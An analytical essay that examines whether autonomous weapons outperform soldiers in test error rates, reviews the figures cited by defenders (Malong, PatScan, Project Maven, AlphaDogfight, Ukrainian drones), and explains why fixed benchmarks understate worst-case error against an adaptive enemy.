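# Why performance comparisons between weapons and soldiers assume a non-adversarial world

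## The comparison between weapons and soldiers, and the critics' reply

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Simple versions have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980 and finds, tracks and fires on its targets without operator input during the engagement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

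States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and have come closer to agreeing on a definition than on rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a UN group of governmental experts, provisionally defines them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a definition, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Two months later the talks ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, while Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions.

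Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons concerns human control and accountability, but part of it concerns error rates. Defenders of these weapons say that armed forces may use them once they make fewer errors than soldiers do. Critics reply that the error rates come from tests in which nobody was trying to make the weapon fail.

### Errors, distinction and tests

Recent systems recognise their targets with a classifier, which is software that assigns an input, such as a camera frame or a radar return, a label from a fixed list (tank, truck, ambulance). In the usual arrangement, which Sari describes, the operator sets a target profile before launch instead of picking out a particular tank. The weapon then searches its area for objects that match the profile, and uses the classifier to determine which ones do.

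An autonomous weapon can miss a real target, such as a tank, or attack something that is not a target, such as a tractor. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they require a closer match before the classifier returns "tank", the weapon will hit fewer tractors but miss more tanks. A weapon that never fired would hit no tractors, but the Department of Defense rules out that solution in its directive, which defines minimising failure as not meaning "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". So the claim that a weapon "errs less" than soldiers is incomplete unless it specifies which error is meant and how often the weapon makes the other one.

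The law of war deals mainly with wrongful attacks. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Lawyers disagree about when an operator must do this if the weapon selects the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible because the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, which nobody has identified at that point. If he is right, the machine must do part of the verifying, and its error rate matters legally as well as morally. The law also protects some enemy soldiers, including those who have surrendered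 or are too badly wounded to fight. An attack on a man can therefore be unlawful even if a classifier correctly identifies him as an enemy soldier.

Developers commonly measure error with a fixed benchmark, a set of test cases that they choose in advance and that does not change in response to the system under test. The benchmark might be ten thousand labelled photographs, or a firing range on which testers have already placed tanks and tractors. The great advantage of such a test is that a machine and a soldier can both take it, so anyone can compare their scores.

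### The comparative argument

The defenders' case, the comparative argument, goes like this:

1. Soldiers often err in war. They kill civilians whom they take for fighters, and they let fighters pass whom they take for civilians.
2. In some role, an autonomous weapon errs less often than soldiers when testers give both the same task, or will do so after further development.
3. A weapon that errs less often in tests will err less often in war.
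4. The standard for a weapon is the performance of the soldiers who would otherwise do the job. It is not perfection.
5. Therefore armed forces may use the weapon in that role once it is ahead in tests. On a stronger version they must, since sending soldiers instead would mean more dead civilians.

The best-known advocate of this comparison is Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has worked on such systems. He holds that robots may one day respect the law of war better than people do, for reasons that include better sensors and the absence of fear and anger. His debate with his critics had roughly two rounds. In the first, the critics disputed the claim that machines make fewer errors. They said that telling lawful targets from unlawful ones depends on context. In many parts of the world, men who have no part in the fighting carry rifles, and a badly wounded soldier may look much like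 one lying in ambush to a sensor. Arkin proposed software that would block unlawful attacks, with a human operator able to step in. The critics answered that the software could not correct mistakes in recognising objects, and that a weapon that has to call an operator loses the speed and independence from radio links that made it attractive.

The defenders' next arguments were harder for the critics to answer. Defenders turned to settings such as submarine warfare or the suppression of air defences, where there are few civilians and military equipment looks distinctive. Some critics granted that a machine might do well there, perhaps better than people. Defenders also argued that weapons should be compared with soldiers' actual conduct, which is often poor. Critics objected on moral grounds that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by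 showing that other armies kill three. On this view, counting the dead is the right test only for someone who already believes that the number of dead is all that matters.

Critics said little in either round about premise 3, the step from tests to war. In the first round they objected that war is complicated, but that objection weakens with each improvement in machine perception. The second-round objection applies even to a weapon that really does outperform soldiers. A critic who rejects premise 3 can accept that the weapon beats soldiers on the benchmark and that soldiers set the standard, and still deny the conclusion.

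### The adversarial reply

That is the adversarial reply. It has five steps:

1. The test figures are averages over cases that no enemy chose.
2. In war, an enemy chooses part of what reaches the weapon's sensors.
3. By searching, the enemy can find cases in which the weapon fails far more often than the tests suggest.
4. Soldiers lose less under the same search.
5. So the test figures do not show that the weapon will do better than soldiers in war.

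Driverless cars are a useful contrast because the comparison between machine and human works rather well for them. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the American robotaxi company's own figures. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a similar gap over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

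Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles belong to a system that may differ from today's. A passenger can still learn something about the next ride from the figures, largely because the other people on the road don't want a crash either, and will brake or step back onto the kerb. Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, contrasts this with war in Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI in War*. Terrorism aside, he says, nobody on the road is "trying to game the system and make the car crash", whereas an intelligent enemy will try to anticipate what a weapon can do and then disable it. The developers respond with a countermeasure, the enemy responds to that, and the exchange continues. Marks still wants these weapons developed, as a deterrent.

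A good average can hide a weakness even on a road without enemies. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Six days after the Burlingame incident, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes, but according to the regulator the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, and these events barely affect its injury statistics. Nobody set up those closures to trap a robotaxi, but an enemy who knew of a similar weakness in a weapon would deliberately create the conditions that trigger it, wherever they would do the most damage.

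Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory drew this distinction in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), where he wrote that machines on the battlefield will have to operate in an "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world". Dust, darkness and rubble are random dangers. They do not become more frequent because a particular classifier handles them badly, so a large enough sample of dusty and dark scenes gives a fair idea of how the classifier will perform in them. A sample of past attacks is a poorer guide, because an enemy can choose its actions to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The enemy Kott describes jams the links between machines, feeds them misleading information and plants malware on them. It also changes its tactics continuously, so the machines must learn from a handful of examples, some of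 them planted to deceive. He was writing about networks of sensors, robots and munitions, and he assumed that humans would control the munitions, so his description of the enemy was not part of an argument for or against autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon also does not dispute step 2, that an enemy will choose part of what the weapon meets. Its directive lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a system will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that has passed the department's senior review must go through it again if the expected countermeasures change substantially. The words "realistic and practicable" matter for step 3, because an input that fools a classifier on a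 laboratory computer is no use to an enemy who cannot produce it in the field, in front of a moving sensor, in time. Critics therefore need to show, with evidence from experiments and past wars, that the weapon fails on cases the enemy can produce. The directive also does not compare weapons with soldiers. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but does not define those levels.

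### The step that critics leave out

Step 4, the claim that soldiers lose less under the same search, often goes unstated. Marks writes at length about what an enemy will do to the AI but does not ask what the same enemy would do to a platoon. Kott mentions the issue in passing, but his remark does not help the critics much: "Both humans and things are susceptible to deception." Armies camouflaged guns and built dummy tanks to deceive human observers long before classifiers existed.

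Without step 4, the reply shows only that tests overstate the weapon's performance. They may overstate the soldiers' performance by even more. Suppose a weapon errs in 2% of test cases and soldiers in 10%, and a determined enemy pushes the weapon's error rate up to 20%. If the same enemy can push the soldiers' rate only to 12%, the critics are right. If it can push their rate to 25%, the weapon is still the better choice, even though the soldiers have lost fewer percentage points (15 against 18). So to conclude that soldiers will do better, critics must show that soldiers lose enough less than the weapon to erase its lead.

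The conclusion in step 5 is only that the test figures do not show the weapon will do better. A more modest critic can support it by arguing that nobody has good grounds for thinking the weapon's lead would hold against an adversary. Since the defenders claim the lead, it seems fair to ask them for the evidence. This version of the argument leaves the comparison open, because it gives no reason to think soldiers are better, and a defender can reply by running the missing test.

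What step 4 must establish also depends on where the soldiers' figure comes from. If soldiers and machine have sat the same fixed benchmark, neither score reflects an enemy's efforts, and the critic has to argue that those efforts would lower the machine's score more than the soldiers'. If the soldiers' figure comes from the record of a real war, it already includes errors they made while an enemy was trying to deceive them. Comparing that figure with a machine's score from a quiet test range favours the machine, and the critic can say so without claiming that soldiers are hard to fool.

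## The figures offered for machine superiority and the tests behind them

The comparative argument depends on premise 2, that in some role an autonomous weapon errs less often than soldiers doing the same task. Defenders give reasons to expect this and cite a few accuracy figures, but the reasons are much stronger than the figures.

### Why a machine might do better

Arkin (2020) argues in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons in war until someone has shown that they "outperform soldiers with respect to noncombatant casualties". He would accept a ban if they turn out not to reduce civilian harm.

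Arkin (2015) gave six reasons for his optimism in an earlier debate in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, while a frightened soldier might shoot. It would have better sensors and no fear or anger, and it could combine information from many sources faster than a person. It should also be free of "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under pressure to force what they see into the story they expect, which Arkin blames in part for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes.

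Arkin does not expect this to hold everywhere. He would use the weapons only in high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians, and only for narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. He also wants soldiers to stay on the battlefield alongside them.

None of the six reasons is a measurement, and Arkin doesn't claim otherwise. His threshold also creates a problem for his policy, because it concerns noncombatant casualties in war and he wants proof before the weapon is used there. The proof therefore has to come from a test that stands in for war, which again depends on premise 3.

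Kevin Jon Heller, who teaches international law at the University of Copenhagen, makes the legal version of the argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that once autonomous weapons follow the law of war at least as well as people do, "the only possible objection to their use in armed conflict would be deontological". That is an objection of principle, such as the view that a machine must never take a life even if it would spare more civilians. Heller adds that states owning such weapons would then have to use them, because Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians.

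Heller also thinks the legal task suits machines better than critics suppose. The law lets a soldier attack anyone in enemy uniform, whatever that person intends, so the attacker only has to recognise the uniform. He treats surrender the same way, because it depends on whether a man has raised his hands or shown a white flag. Feigned surrender is harder, but he believes it fools soldiers too. He grants that a human would sometimes do better, for example when children play with realistic guns and only their mother's frightened face suggests it is a game. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a more recent defence, similarly holds that critics misunderstand what distinction requires.

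In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller break distinction down into testable steps. In one scenario, a civilian truck full of building supplies is parked where enemy forces are operating. To leave it alone, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. In the other scenario, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker has to recognise that their clothes are ordinary and carry no armed group's badge, that they are cutting grass and not digging in, and that the sickles are not rifles.

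American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook a group of grass-cutters for a threat. They took the women for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass. They took the sickles for guns, and earlier attacks nearby made the scene look hostile. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old. Trabucco and Heller connect errors like these to psychological experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, and gunners expecting the enemy were more likely to call an unknown vehicle hostile.

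They argue that a machine would not get tired, or assume that civilians are armed just because it is armed itself. The claim about tiredness seems right, but the one about expectations seems too hasty, because a classifier trained mostly on footage of fighters can also be biased towards seeing fighters. Its developers can at least measure that bias and try to correct it.

In 2022, Trabucco and Heller, two prominent defenders of comparing machines with soldiers, wrote that systematic comparison was "completely absent" from the debate. They did not claim to have shown that machines would win, and they proposed a research programme to make the comparison. Researchers would list the mental tasks that each legal rule demands, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them today, estimate how much each could improve, and identify the situations in which one would outperform the other.

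### Malong's photographs

Heller writes that a system from Malong Technologies, a Chinese company, can sort millions of pictures of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories and gets 94.78% of them right, which he regards as equal to human performance. By this reasoning, a machine that can do this can also recognise a uniform.

Heller took the figure from the legal scholar Elliot Winter. In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) thought that machines might already surpass people at observing and recognising things, but he concluded that using autonomous weapons at that level of technology would be unlawful because machine judgement lagged behind. Winter relied on a press release from Malong Technologies (2017), which announced the company's victory in an image-recognition contest called WebVision. The contest covered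 a thousand everyday categories, which the company described as running "from dogs to airplanes", and was not limited to the clothes and furniture that Malong's software recognises for shops.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) describe the contest in *WebVision Challenge*. They took the categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose annual competition drove much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s. They then searched Google Images and Flickr for each category and collected about 2.4 million photographs, on which the entrants trained their programs. These training photographs are the "millions" in Heller's description. The test used 50,000 other photographs, fifty for each category.

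The organisers' selection method made the test photographs unusually clear. They asked three crowd workers whether each candidate matched its label and kept only those that at least two confirmed. About a third failed in the first round. Removing bad labels is sensible for comparing programs fairly, but it also removes many of the pictures that people find doubtful, which are the ones that matter in war.

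The scoring was also generous, because each program submitted five labels for a photograph and got the point if any of them was correct. ETH Zurich's *challenge results* list Malong's best score as 0.9478, which the organisers' closing slides (WebVision, 2017) describe as a "top-5" accuracy, meaning five guesses. Malong Technologies reported that, on the photographs used during development, its best single network was wrong 6.2% of the time with five guesses and 20.3% of the time with one. A weapon that has to decide whether to fire gets only one guess, but 20.3% is not an estimate of how often it would err, because many of the network's errors were probably confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog.

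Such a score depends heavily on the test. The next year, the contest's organisers raised the number of categories from one thousand to five thousand, and the winning team, from Baidu and Beihang University, reached 79.25% with five guesses, according to ETH Zurich.

Malong's press release puts human performance at between 94% and 94.9% "on the same task" and gives no source. The upper figure matches a human error rate of 5.1% in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the report on the older competition, which came from one person labelling 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Malong's program labelled different photographs, from WebVision, using the same categories. The claim of parity therefore compares a machine on one test with one person on another.

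ImageNet's thousand categories include "military uniform" and "assault rifle", along with dog breeds and kitchen tools. But they do not distinguish one army's uniform from another's, as Heller's example requires. The people who posted the photographs also had no reason to make a program misread them.

Image recognition has improved enormously since 2017, so someone defending the comparison could easily replace 94.78% with a higher figure, but a higher score on the same kind of test would still leave these gaps. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which describes the first program to beat the 5.1% human figure, already warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

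### PatScan and the toy guns

Heller's other figure is for recognising guns. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, had imagined a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and argued that a machine might detect only someone running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller replies that telling a toy from a real gun is object recognition, at which machines excel. His example is PatScan, a security product from Patriot One, which he says can recognise certain weapons, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with "nearly 95% certainty".

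His article with Trabucco gives the same figure as "nearly 95 percent accuracy". Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right in a given set, while certainty usually refers to the score a classifier attaches to a single answer. A badly calibrated classifier can be 95% certain and usually wrong. Neither article gives the number of cases, the mix of armed and unarmed people, or a human guard's score on the same job. Neither mentions toy guns among the things PatScan had to tell apart.

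Even if the figure measures accuracy, it leaves out most of what distinction requires. Suppose PatScan spots 95% of rifles and wrongly raises the alarm for 5% of people without one. If one visitor in ten thousand carries a rifle, the system will flag about 500 innocent people for each gunman it finds. A guard can catch these errors by looking in a bag, but a weapon that fires on the alarm would shoot the people it wrongly flagged.

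Unlike the photograph contest, PatScan has a natural adversary, because it detects hidden weapons and people who smuggle guns into buildings try to hide them. A serious test would therefore employ people to sneak guns past it. There is no sign that anyone did this to produce the "nearly 95%" figure.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), a political theorist and an ethicist of war, criticize both figures in a symposium on Heller's article. They describe the Malong figure as company material and trace the PatScan figure to a promotional video for a product for places like shopping malls and hotels. They argue that firms with a financial stake publish results from narrow settings, and scholars then apply those results to war. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will outperform people morally in battle "an article of faith". They also quote the researcher Paddy Walker, who warns that small differences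 between training data and the battlefield, or an enemy who poisons the data, can change how a weapon behaves.

Schwarz and Renic's complaint about self-interested companies is stronger against PatScan than against Malong, because independent organisers ran the photograph contest behind Malong's score and published the same figure. The problem with Malong's score is what the contest measured. Schwarz and Renic also make a deeper objection, which a better test would not answer, that war is not an engineering problem and that scoring people and machines on one scale already favours the machine.

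Heller closed the symposium with a reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). In the original article he had called the human side of the comparison "even more important" than the machine side, and his case on that side rests mainly on evidence that people reason badly under stress. He could drop both figures and keep most of his argument, but he would have no number for the machine's performance.

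### Soldiers and machines on the same job

Better evidence comes from tests in which people and machines did the same work. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, uses AI to find military objects in drone and satellite imagery. Katrina Manson reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in February 2024 on its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The task closest to the one Heller has in mind was identifying a tank, which soldiers in the corps did correctly 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure could drop below 30%.

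These numbers are nearly three years old, and today's systems are likely to do better. They cover missed tanks but not tractors mistaken for tanks. Performance drops in snow, which an enemy can wait for, but without knowing how soldiers did in the same snow, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop is due to the machine's own weakness.

Maven's advantage was speed. One operator told Manson that he could approve 80 targets in an hour with the system and 30 without it. This complicates the comparison between weapons and soldiers, which is usually based on error rates. If a system errs half as often per target but handles 80 targets in the time that soldiers handle 30, it makes a third more mistakes per hour. The effect on civilian deaths then depends on whether the army uses the extra speed to attack more targets or to finish sooner.

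The best-known victory of a machine over a military professional happened in a simulator. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16 fighter jets. The winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds.

Unlike the photograph contest and the published Maven figures, this test included an opponent who was trying to make the machine lose. The pilot changed his tactics in the last round and survived longer, though he still lost. But five short fights gave him little time to look for a weakness, and the rules prevented most of the ways a real enemy would look for one. The aircraft had only guns. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, so the pilot could not hide, jam a radar or send out a decoy. The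 program also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. It never had to choose whom to shoot, because the only other aircraft was the enemy.

DARPA and the Air Force later moved the experiment into the air. In 2023 a modified F-16 under AI control flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 over California, with safety pilots on board. Officials announced the flights the following year but did not disclose who had won.

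The war in Ukraine has produced a comparison in combat against a real opponent. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, against 10 to 20% for drones under manual control. Much of the gain comes from no longer needing a radio link that the enemy can jam. A human operator typically picks the target before the software takes over, so the figure reflects steering and is little evidence of how well the machines handle distinction.

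### The soldier's score

These results support a narrower claim than premise 2. Programs can sort clear photographs into a fixed list of categories about as well as a careful person, outfly a good pilot when they know exactly where he is, and hold a drone on a target that someone else has chosen. The machine did worse than people at identifying tanks, the only test here that resembles distinction.

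The machine's numbers will probably improve, but progress in AI does not settle what number to use for the soldier. Human performance is hard to define even for photographs. In the ImageNet report, GoogLeNet, Google's winning program that year, did worse than one person and much better than another. The first person, who practised on 500 photographs before taking the test, had the 5.1% error rate, while GoogLeNet erred on 6.8% of the same 1,500 photographs. The second person practised on only 100 photographs and erred on 12.0% of the 258 they labelled, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

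The result also changes when two people's answers are combined. On the 204 photographs that both people labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. Soldiers seldom work alone, and nobody has settled whether a weapon should have to beat one soldier, the average soldier or a squad.

The two sides in the legal debate compare the weapon with different soldiers. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Heller cites among the critics, describe the usual standard as a "competent and conscientious" soldier. Heller and Arkin use soldiers as they are, frightened and short of sleep. A weapon could therefore outperform actual soldiers and still do worse than a competent and conscientious one.

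The person and the program in the ImageNet report also made different mistakes. About 37% of the practised person's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between more than 120 kinds of dog. GoogLeNet made more errors on small or thin objects and on photographs with colour filters, and people did better with odd angles and partly hidden objects. An average over all the photographs counts confusing two dog breeds the same as missing a partly hidden object, so it can hide the difference that would matter on a battlefield.

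The labels used to score these tests contain errors. The 2014 report estimated, from a check of 1,500 test photographs, that about 0.3% of ImageNet's labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked the competition's validation photographs far more thoroughly and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the photographs needed more than one label, and that 3.8% showed nothing from the thousand categories. Correcting the labels raised the scores of multimodal language models, which handle text as well as images, by 5 to 6%. By comparison, Malong's 94.78% and the human 94.9% differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. Labels in war are much less reliable, because someone has to decide afterwards whether a dead man was a fighter, and that person often belongs to the army that killed him.

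Defenders usually take their figures for soldiers' performance from the record of past wars, which lacks a proper denominator. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. That figure is high partly because so few vehicles were lost in other ways. If the other losses had been a hundred instead of eight, the same 27 mistakes would have made up 21%. They also write that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. That share could also rise either because soldiers made more mistakes or because they caused less harm in other ways.

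*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, which defends the weapons against the charge of unreliability, objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The objection applies equally to soldiers. Calculating their error rate would require knowing how often they looked at a possible target and judged it correctly. Armies may investigate when soldiers shoot girls who are cutting grass, but nobody writes a report when a patrol recognizes the girls' sickles as tools and walks on.

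## Average error and worst-case error

Maven's score on tanks and the soldiers' score are both averages over whatever tanks happened to be in the test. The critics are talking about the error rate on the cases an enemy would pick, which can be very high even when a system's average error is low.

### Two scores for one system

Let x stand for a single case, such as one view of one vehicle through one sensor. Let L(x) be the loss on that case, a number for how badly the system handles it. In the simplest scheme the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Let P(x) be the share of cases that x makes up in some mix of situations. Then:

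average error = Σ P(x) · L(x), summed over all cases x in the mix

In words, multiply the loss on each case by how common the case is, and add up the results. With losses of 0 and 1, this is the fraction of cases that the system gets wrong. Now let S be the set of cases that a particular opponent can produce. Then:

worst-case error = max L(x), taken over all cases x in S

Worst-case error is the largest loss over everything the opponent could present. P(x) no longer appears in the formula, because the opponent decides how often each case turns up. A case that turns up once in a million cases therefore counts as much as one that turns up every minute.

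Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call these quantities expected risk and worst-case risk. They note that a model with low expected risk can still do arbitrarily badly on any given input. Their worst case covers everything the data source could generate. For a weapon, it makes more sense to define S by what the enemy can do, which is narrower in some ways and wider in others. An enemy can't make it snow in July, but it can build an inflatable missile launcher unlike anything in the weapon's test data.

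Researchers who study image classifiers mostly use a compromise between the two, which Uesato and colleagues call adversarial risk:

adversarial risk = Σ P(x) · [max L(x′), over all x′ within a small distance of x]

One kind of test picks the starting photograph at random and lets the opponent alter it slightly. This is easier to compute than searching every possible image, and the testers know the right answer because a slightly altered picture of a tank is still a picture of a tank. But this isn't the true worst case, because a real attacker can often choose the starting photograph too, as Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda*.

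Average error is also much easier to measure. Testers draw cases at random from the mix and count the errors, which gives an unbiased estimate. To measure worst-case error they have to search S, and they may miss the worst case, so a search can prove that the worst-case error is high, but a failed search does not prove that it is low. When Uesato and colleagues searched harder than the designers of one defended image classifier had, its measured accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10%.

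### Same conditions, changed conditions, chosen inputs

How well a test score predicts future error depends on where the later cases come from. If they come from the same mix as the test cases, the score is a fair estimate of that error, and a longer test makes it more precise. Statisticians developed their methods for this setting. Goodfellow describes two assumptions behind it, that later cases follow the same distribution as earlier ones and that each case is independent of the others.

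When conditions change, the distribution of inputs shifts, even if nobody is trying to cause errors. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, gave in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles, using a different sensor that looked almost straight down. According to Simpson, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task.

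The 90% in the headline is the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured success rate, and three in four of those answers were wrong. Defense One reports that the program performed well in perfect conditions but gives no figure, so the size of the drop is unknown. Military Times later overstated how realistic the test was, writing that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One describes a test with a second sensor.

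Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that programs become brittle in this way when they train on too many images from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, but an air force can't easily do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles, because their owners control who sees them.

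No enemy was trying to fool this program, so this is a case of changed conditions. The third situation, chosen inputs, could look exactly the same on the sensor. The Air Force chose the overhead angle, but the enemy decides how many missiles to park together. An enemy who learned that groups of missiles confuse the program would park them in groups every time. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the input is unusual.

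An opponent who chooses the inputs can break both of the assumptions that Goodfellow describes. They can break the first by presenting things that were rare or absent in the test, and the second by repeating whatever works. Repetition alone is enough to ruin a good average. Goodfellow imagines a classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may show it 10,000 pictures. The attacker shows it ordinary, unaltered pictures until it gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average. The attacker then shows that picture 9,950 more times, which raises the classifier's error rate to 99.51%.

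With an ordinary error rate r and m attempts, the error rate under this attack is about 1 − 1/(r · m). To hold it to 5% over 10,000 attempts, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. That is 200 times lower than 2%, and the classifier would still fail against an attacker with enough further attempts.

The attack works only if the attacker can make many attempts at little risk or expense and see the results. Goodfellow compares two attackers who want to get past a face-recognition system at a guarded door by wearing specially patterned glasses. One has to test the glasses at the door and risks arrest each time, while the other buys the same system and tests glasses at home until a pair works. An army that can only learn about a weapon by driving real tanks in front of it is like the first attacker. An army that has captured the weapon, or has a supply of cheap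 decoys and a good view of what the weapon hits, is closer to the second.

### How many tricks it takes to erase a lead

Since the enemy controls only part of what a weapon meets, it matters how large that part is. Take some invented numbers. A machine errs on 3% of ordinary cases and on 90% of trick cases, meaning cases that an enemy has set up to mislead it. A soldier errs on 10% of ordinary cases and 30% of trick cases. If tricks make up a share q of all cases, then:

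machine's average error = 0.03 · (1 − q) + 0.90 · q = 0.03 + 0.87q

soldier's average error = 0.10 · (1 − q) + 0.30 · q = 0.10 + 0.20q

The machine and the soldier have equal error rates when 0.67q = 0.07, where q is the share of tricks, so q is about 10.4%. The machine errs less often below that share, and the soldier errs less often above it.

| Share of trick cases | Machine's error | Soldier's error |
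|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 20.0% |

A fixed benchmark without tricks measures only the first row, where the machine errs less than a third as often as the soldier. Cutting the machine's error on ordinary cases from 3% to zero would raise the break-even share only from 10.4% to 14.3%. Cutting its error on tricks from 90% to 60% would raise the share to 18.9%, but the benchmark would not show that improvement.

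Defenders can fairly reply that 90% and 30% are made up, and that with other numbers the machine keeps its lead whatever the enemy does. If the machine erred on 25% of tricks and the soldier on 30%, there would be no break-even point. The example identifies the three quantities that a benchmark leaves out (the machine's error rate on tricks, the soldier's error rate on tricks, and the share of tricks), but it doesn't favour soldiers.

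The soldier's 30% also has to be measured against tricks that work on soldiers, because an enemy facing soldiers would use those. Testing soldiers on tricks devised against the machine would make them look better than they are. A fair comparison tests each against the tricks that work best on it.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison between two real image classifiers, one undefended and one trained to resist small malicious alterations. The resistant model makes more errors on ordinary pictures and fewer under attack, so choosing it is worthwhile only if attackers of the expected kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. A third model beats the resistant one on ordinary pictures and the undefended one under attack, but it is not the best choice at any frequency of attack. Gilmer and colleagues also report Goodfellow's view that it is usually too optimistic to assume that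 an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. The frequency of attack is harder to estimate for a weapon than for a photo app, because the enemy can attack more often once its tricks prove worthwhile, as far as its resources allow.

### What a clean test leaves out

The testers in the example above knew that trick cases existed. In a second invented example, the testers don't know this, and their weapon makes no errors in 3,000 trials, each using a case drawn at random from a realistic mix. If its true average error were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 trials would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average error is below about 0.1%.

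Suppose also that one type of case makes up 1 in 10,000 of the mix, and the weapon always gets it wrong. The chance that none of the 3,000 trials includes it is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74%. The testers' statement about the average remains true, since this type adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error. But an enemy who discovers it can present it every time, and the weapon will then fail every time.

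Even in the 26% of tests that include this type of case, the testers will probably see a single error in 3,000 trials and report an error rate of 0.03%. They would have to investigate that error to discover that it is repeatable. They would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of including this type of case at all. If the enemy invents it after the test, no number of trials would have found it.

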